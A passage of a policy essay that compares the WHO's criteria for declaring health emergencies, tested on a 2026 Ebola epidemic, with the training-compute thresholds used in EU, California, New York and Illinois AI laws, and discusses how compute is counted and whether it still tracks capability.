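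The argument for numerical triggers is that officials can hesitate. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a study of mpox by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The study's author, Els Torreele, said that by 2023 there were signs that cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024". A numerical rule could have forced someone to respond to those signs earlier. Governments and manufacturers would also know in advance what to prepare for.

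Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, argues that by the time any emergency is declared, action has already come too late for many people, and that governments should invest in local health care before outbreaks grow. This is a reason not to rely on alarms alone, whether a numerical trigger or an official's judgement sets them off.

More alert levels would also make experts less hesitant. When they can only declare a worldwide alarm or stay silent, they wait for better evidence because a false alarm is embarrassing and costly. With a lower level, they could warn governments early, then raise or withdraw the warning as evidence arrived. But governments might ignore every level except the highest.

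A numerical threshold could also force a decision without determining its outcome, though the regulations contain no such rule. For example, once a disease was spreading locally in three countries, the Director-General might have to convene the committee within 48 hours and publish an answer on each of the four criteria within a week. This would be a "soft" trigger, like the Medicare warning, because the Director-General could still decide that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

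### The first test: Ebola in 2026

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda but before convening an Emergency Committee. He said in remarks published by WHO (2026) that no Director-General had done this before. The regulations had allowed it since their 2005 revision if the affected countries agreed.

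WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out what he knew. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala. Both patients had travelled from the DRC, and they had no apparent link to each other.

A trigger based on confirmed cases would have needed a threshold of ten or lower to fire that day. Tedros relied instead on signs that the outbreak was much larger than the count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggests that testing had found only a small part of the outbreak. At least four health workers had died with Ebola-like symptoms, and clusters of deaths had appeared across Ituri. Within three days the DRC had 51 confirmed and almost 600 suspected cases.

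A drafter could turn some of these signs into conditions, such as a minimum share of positive tests. But 13 samples are too few for a reliable percentage, and the first signs of the next epidemic may be different. These two problems are the best evidence so far for letting an official decide when to raise the first alarm.

Tedros also determined that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points. WHO assessed the risk as high in the DRC and the surrounding region and low worldwide. By 22 May it had raised its assessment for the DRC to very high, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

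Because the global risk was low, the decision not to declare a pandemic emergency was reasonable. However, the May determination explains why the epidemic met each part of the PHEIC definition but not why it wasn't a pandemic emergency. Governments could not tell from it which of the four criteria the epidemic had not met, or how much worse it would have to become to meet them.

The epidemic then grew quickly, and the committee met twice more.

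| Date of decision | Cases | Deaths | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | 1 confirmed, 80 suspected | PHEIC, not a pandemic emergency |
| After the meeting of 18 August | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,300 | Still a PHEIC, not a pandemic emergency |
| 18 November | 11,613 confirmed | 5,678 | Still a PHEIC |

The August figures come from Tedros's opening speech to the committee, as reported in Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026). He said the epidemic was already the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record and "far from being under control". The committee was gravely concerned about its growth, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that it still did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The November figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo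 virus* (2026). A week later the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

By then the epidemic arguably met the criterion for health systems, at least in the DRC. Of the 720 deaths reported there in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. The epidemic less clearly met the criterion for spread. Uganda had stopped transmission, and its last new case before the August meeting was on 16 July. France had detected the virus in a traveller. Kenya and Nigeria had both had cases, but by mid-November they were partway through the 42 days without a new case needed to declare their outbreaks over.

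Under a rule that simply counted countries, this would have qualified as a wide international epidemic, because at least five countries had confirmed cases. A rule requiring many deaths in a second country would have avoided that error but repeated the mistake of the pandemic bonds. The words "to and within multiple States" let WHO distinguish a few imported cases from wide spread.

The same words are less clear when applied to future spread. In August Tedros described the risk of further spread across international borders as "high", and a high risk of wide spread satisfies the first criterion. The two statements are compatible if he expected more imported cases but no large outbreaks abroad. A health minister in a neighbouring country could reasonably have read them differently.

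The quick declaration did not bring the epidemic under control either. On 24 August, the Independent Panel warned in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that this could become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history. Tedros told the committee that the virus "had a big head start" because it had circulated for some time before anyone detected it. Fighting in eastern DRC also kept health workers from reaching patients. Different criteria for the declaration would not have solved either problem, since officials and formulas both depend on someone finding the first cases.

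### What a declaration changes

A PHEIC leads mostly to advice. In May WHO recommended that the DRC and Uganda screen departing travellers, monitor patients' contacts for 21 days and declare emergencies under their own laws. It did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers. The regulations define such recommendations as non-binding, so a government that closes its border does not break them merely by ignoring this advice. Stronger effects have to come from national law, such as a law that gives officials extra powers during a national emergency.

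The 2024 amendments added obligations concerning medical products. Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must assess which vaccines, treatments and tests countries need, publish the results, and help distribute the products fairly. If a country requests a product's technical file so that its regulator can assess the product, WHO must share the file within 30 days, provided the manufacturer has consented. Governments must help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

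Habibi and colleagues warn that these duties may be a "poisoned chalice" for WHO. WHO must remove barriers to access, but it does not control patents, prices or technology transfer. If poorer countries again wait longest for vaccines, they can blame WHO for failing in a duty it lacked the means to carry out.

All these duties begin with an ordinary PHEIC. The amended regulations contain no duty that applies only in a pandemic emergency, although Health Policy Watch reported when countries adopted the amendments that such an emergency would "trigger more effective international collaboration". If Tedros had declared the Ebola epidemic a pandemic emergency in August, governments would have received a stronger warning, but their legal obligations would have stayed the same.

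The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States, which had led the push to amend the regulations, rejected the amendments in July 2025.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that countries adopted in May 2025, would give the higher level its own legal effect. Under its system for sharing pathogens and benefits, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. During a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its current production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

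Suppose a participating company makes 10 million doses of a vaccine a month. After a pandemic emergency is declared, WHO would expect to receive 2 million of them, including at least 1 million for free. For a PHEIC that is not a pandemic emergency, like the Ebola epidemic, the agreement sets no percentage and leaves the rules on access to products to an annex.

None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, which has to settle how the sharing system will work. They missed the original deadline of May 2026. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish the text for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026) reported that Tedros was citing the recent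 outbreaks as a reason to complete the agreement.

The criteria have so far faced little pressure, because nobody gains or loses much from the difference between a PHEIC and a pandemic emergency. But under the agreement, the same four criteria would determine where up to a fifth of a manufacturer's output goes. Countries without vaccine factories would want an early declaration and a late ending, while manufacturers and governments that had already ordered the doses might want the reverse. Both sides could use the vague phrase "at high risk of" to support their case. Publishing an answer on each criterion, with the evidence, would at least make it harder for the Director-General to give in to either side unnoticed.

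## How laws use training compute as a trigger

The trigger in AI laws is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, whereas the head of the WHO judges a pandemic emergency against four qualitative criteria. The laws leave developers to calculate this number themselves. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but can go on selling the model.

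### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of numbers called parameters. Before training, the developer splits a large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. That gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

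C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but well below the one in California and New York. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 167 trillion tokens, more than eight times as much text.

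The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, developers count only the parameters in use, because the total would give too high a result.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed for 28 days, perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts either method. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

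### What the count includes

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative total that also includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by AI models).

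An invented developer shows how much this matters.

| Use of compute | Operations | Counts towards the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (70 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens) | 7.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including text the developer threw away | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Safety tests | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
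| Failed experiments | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |

Pre-training alone would leave this model below the threshold. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the law covers it.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic text even if the developer discards some of that text, because the developer had to generate all of it to find the good part. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download does not count, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. The Commission also excludes compute used for experiments that only give researchers information.

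The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute used for the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can remain below the threshold even if the larger one is far above it.

The estimate also has a margin of error, which developers must aim to keep within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The uncertainty matters less for a model trained with several times the threshold amount.

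Any further training by the original developer counts toward the model's total, even after release. Other companies that modify a model usually do not take on its developer's duties, but under the guidelines they do if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a third is 4 × 10^24. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute. In 2025 it thought few modifications would reach this limit.

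New York counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The definition, published by the New York State Senate, does not mention synthetic data. The law covers any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. On that wording, a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model does not qualify.

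### Who does the counting

When a law uses training compute as a trigger, the developer measures the compute and reports that its model has crossed the threshold. By contrast, the US Department of Labor calculates the rates for Extended Benefits, and a public health agency published the case counts for Germany's emergency brake.

A compute trigger can apply to a training run that is still being planned, whereas an unemployment trigger applies only after people have lost their jobs. A developer has to reserve chips and money months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will take. The Commission expects an estimate before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to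 monitor its actual use in case the total rises. New York's law also covers developers that have only begun training.

The disadvantage is that regulators depend on the companies they regulate for information. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify figures such as compute use. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

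Independent checks are possible in principle. Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data. But a developer with its own data centres has no outside cloud company to confirm its figure, so regulators would need its hardware records or the power to inspect them.

### The EU: a presumption the developer can challenge

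The AI Act's rules on thresholds are in two short articles. Under Article 51 of the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training compute is above the 10^25 threshold.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission and may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The developer must supply the evidence, such as test results or a forecast of them. It might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far weaker than the leading ones. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the law already requires developers to manage the risks.

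The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

If a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission can also designate it as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Under Germany's emergency brake, an incidence of 101 counted and one of 99 did not. The EU threshold instead determines who has the burden of proof. The developer has to show that a model above 10^25 does not belong in the category, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does.

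The two articles give developers no right to request a reassessment when a model that crossed the compute threshold becomes outdated. These developers can make their case when they notify the Commission, but afterwards they depend on it to raise the threshold or change the criteria. Developers of designated models, by contrast, can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again every six months, if they have new reasons.

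Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks for as long as it is in use
- report serious incidents, including cases in which someone steals the model or it copies itself out of the developer's systems
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attacks

Developers who release a model free and open-source also lose an exemption if the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. They must then write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on it.

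The guidelines set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for counting a model as general-purpose. This threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the law, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice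 can settle what the law means.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

### The United States: from a federal order to state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first government use of a compute threshold. It required US companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

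For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but one appeared to have reached the biological one. The separate threshold made sense because a model for designing viruses could be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot needs. The EU and state thresholds apply to models with broad abilities and have no biological category, so they would generally not cover a specialised biological model.

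President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had not passed the threshold as a statute, so it ended with the order.

California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

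All frontier developers in California must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that covered models with both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered any model that a developer produced by distilling such a model, according to the bill text kept by the New York State Senate. The governor negotiated changes with legislators and signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act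 for Frontier AI Models*. The final definition of a frontier model, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, omits both the cost condition and the distillation clause. Like California, New York now reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. New York adds a form of registration, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years (section 1428 of the state's business law; New York State Senate, *Large frontier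 developer disclosure*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law that same month.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audits start in 2028 and check whether a large developer has met the requirements for its safety framework. The audits will not catch a developer that undercounts its compute and so never hires an auditor.

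In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still counted California, New York and Illinois as the states with such laws.

| | Threshold in operations | Second condition | Main consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
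| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish information on models, report incidents; large developers also follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | Report incidents; large developers also register and follow a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Similar to California and New York, plus yearly audits for large developers from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
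| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Notify the government, share red-team results | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate models with dangerous abilities but could not usefully list those abilities in advance. The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely what a general-purpose model must be able to do. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, so a law needs only one threshold.

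The main evidence for this proxy comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute. A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions could barely add, subtract or multiply, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

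Some researchers argue that such jumps come from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady progress can look like a sudden leap. The article argues in response that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a mathematics question is either right or wrong. Either way, a developer cannot be sure what a much larger model can do until it has trained one. That uncertainty is a reason to examine large models closely, but it does not show that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26.

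A developer that expects to cross the threshold can also improve its security before training starts, when there is not yet a valuable model to steal. A trigger based on test results would come too late for this.

Heim also values compute as a trigger because it spares small developers. He assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for a leading AI chip. If such chips run at half their peak speed, as in the earlier calculation, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million and 10^26 about $100 million. University researchers and most start-ups cannot pay that for a single training run. Heim calls the hourly price optimistic, and the totals exclude staff and earlier experiments. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations become able to afford training runs that cross a fixed threshold.

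The states' revenue condition protects small companies more directly, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model above 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties that apply only to large developers. New York's original cost condition would have covered that start-up if it spent more than $100 million on computing for the model, but the same model would have fallen outside the law once cheaper chips brought that cost down to $100 million or less. A better second condition might combine revenue with spending on training, so that a company could not avoid the heavier duties just because it had not started selling its product.

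### Scrutiny, not an emergency

Heim describes the compute threshold as a trigger for further evaluation. It is meant to let the government see which models are coming and act if one proves dangerous. Laws on particular uses of AI, such as medicine or hiring, have to deal with most other harms.

This limited purpose justifies a threshold that catches many harmless models. Suppose that examining a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and failing to examine a dangerous one does 999. The cut-off for weighing false alarms against misses, C_F / (C_F + C_M), is then 0.1%, so scrutiny is worthwhile if more than one model in 1,000 is dangerous. If crossing the threshold instead banned the model, a false alarm might do 500 units of harm, because people would lose a useful product, and the cut-off would rise to about 33%. Training compute alone can hardly show that a model is that likely to be dangerous.

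For this reason, proposals to attach a pause or a ban to the existing thresholds would also need other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do or reports of what it has done.

The Commission's first months of enforcement followed this order. In November 2026 it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The incidents prompted these questions, not the amount of training compute. If the answers were alarming, the Commission would have to decide separately whether to evaluate a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

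## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding. But OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5, the weaker model, above GPT-5.

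A threshold can still work despite some errors like this, because it only has to divide models into two groups. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations still covers most of the leading companies' main models, along with a growing number of ordinary ones. The 10^26 threshold in the US state laws covers far fewer models and has probably missed some of the most capable.

### The same ability for less compute

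Developers keep finding better training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, far below the EU threshold of 10^25.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which it halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. That study covered only pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho included later stages of training and made a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per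 Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What an ability that took 10^25 operations needs two years later |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^23 |
| 16- to 60-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^21 |

If the training compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take only 10^23 two years later, which is the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

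The MIRI estimate measures how fast models trained with less compute catch up with an ability that another model already has, which is the rate that matters most for a threshold. But it comes from a line fitted to the few models that were most efficient for their time. Ho warns that this method can produce absurd results, in one case a rate of 30,000-fold a year.

Small developers may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In its experiments, as Ho describes them, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this holds for today's models, a developer far below the threshold gains less from new methods than one above it. However, the largest experiments used 10^18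 operations, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the level, Epoch AI estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and small models trained on the output of large ones. A regulator should not use the price decline to adjust a compute threshold, because a training run takes the same number of operations whether the chips are cheap or expensive.

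### Capable open models near or below the line

Some Chinese developers publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate training compute with the formula of six operations per parameter per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count under EU rules and may have pushed the total above the threshold. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning abilities were three to six months behind those of the best models.

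Later in 2026, DeepSeek trained a model with less than half the compute it had used for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion training tokens and at most 16 billion parameters in use per token, which implies about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model's knowledge, reasoning and coding after pre-training were comparable to V4-Pro's. The finished model matched leading closed models on several standard tests of computer work but was behind them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

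Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a harder case for the US state laws. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. If Moonshot trained it on the same 45 trillion tokens, pre-training took 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would have required about 160 trillion tokens or a very large amount of further training. Yet codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models at the time, with 57.1 points against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

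| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training | Uncertain | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 × 10^25 for pre-training, if it had 45 trillion tokens | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 4.3 × 10^24 for pre-training | Probably not | No |

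American models have fallen below the higher threshold too. In September 2025, the month California adopted SB 53, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 operations, so most leading models up to then were below the law's threshold.

### Computation after training

GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned general abilities from text (pre-training). New post-training methods taught models to reason through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimated that a developer who spent $2 million on post-training with these methods could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training as had previously taken $200 million.

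Post-training compute still counts towards the EU's total, although the shift towards post-training makes that total a weaker proxy for capability. The total excludes inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions. Users can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that all apply to training and none to inference.

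Adding inference compute to the total would be difficult because the same model can run for a second on one question and a day on another. Once the model's weights are public, the developer cannot know how long it runs. A limit on inference would have to apply to users or to the companies that operate the computers.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget. Training compute can therefore grow even as models do more reasoning during use, and the largest models may again be the most capable for a while.

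### Small models trained on the output of large ones

Distillation can save far more compute than a few months of improvements in training methods. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could make a close copy with 3 × 10^24 operations.

EU rules do not count the large model's compute toward the small model's total. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes that a company could therefore keep the large model off the EU market and sell only the small one there. He adds that this strategy might fail because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. To do so, the Commission would first have to notice the model.

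Harned gives another example for which no compute total works well. Researchers combined six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers, and the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an instruction-following test. It is unclear under the laws whether a regulator should add up the compute of all six models or count each one separately.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company that removes a model's safeguards this way stays far below one-third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which the EU would make it responsible for the modified model.

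### Ordinary models above the line

Hardware growth causes the opposite error. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a $10 million training run would cost about $3 million three years later. Data centres have also grown. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, each using twice the EU threshold. He expected a Microsoft site to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

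By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have been. The oil company Aramco had trained one of the 33. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, trained with an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 operations, did not clearly outperform the best models from competitors.

Epoch AI estimated most of these totals because developers had stopped publishing them. For several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it inferred compute from test scores. Those estimates cannot show whether compute predicts ability, because the method assumes that it does. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25.

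Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The range for 2027 was 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the EU's evaluation unit still had the 36 staff it had in the summer of 2026, that would be three to eight models per person.

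### Should the number go up or down?

The two errors need opposite corrections. A threshold meant to catch any model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, but one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day has to rise with the largest training runs, which Epoch AI finds have grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^25 operations, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by two-thirds each year, and the largest runs keep growing fivefold. After two years, the first threshold would have to be 1.1 × 10^24 and the second 2.5 × 10^26, which is 225 times higher.

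The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the compute threshold as those models improve. The state laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm, and a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear, which suggests a lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities become widely available in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer. The training compute of such models will usually be far below either threshold.

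A fixed threshold is a compromise between the two aims. It could be reasonable if society adapts, for example if software companies use the newest models to repair flaws that older ones can exploit. Heim also doubts that better algorithms automatically require a new threshold. But adaptation is much easier for software than for vaccines, so it is a weak reason to keep the threshold fixed for every kind of harm.

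### The critics and the first-filter defence

Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In *Beyond FLOPs*, published by a Harvard law journal, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that such thresholds will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They add that developers might stop training just below the threshold and release models that make more mistakes than necessary.

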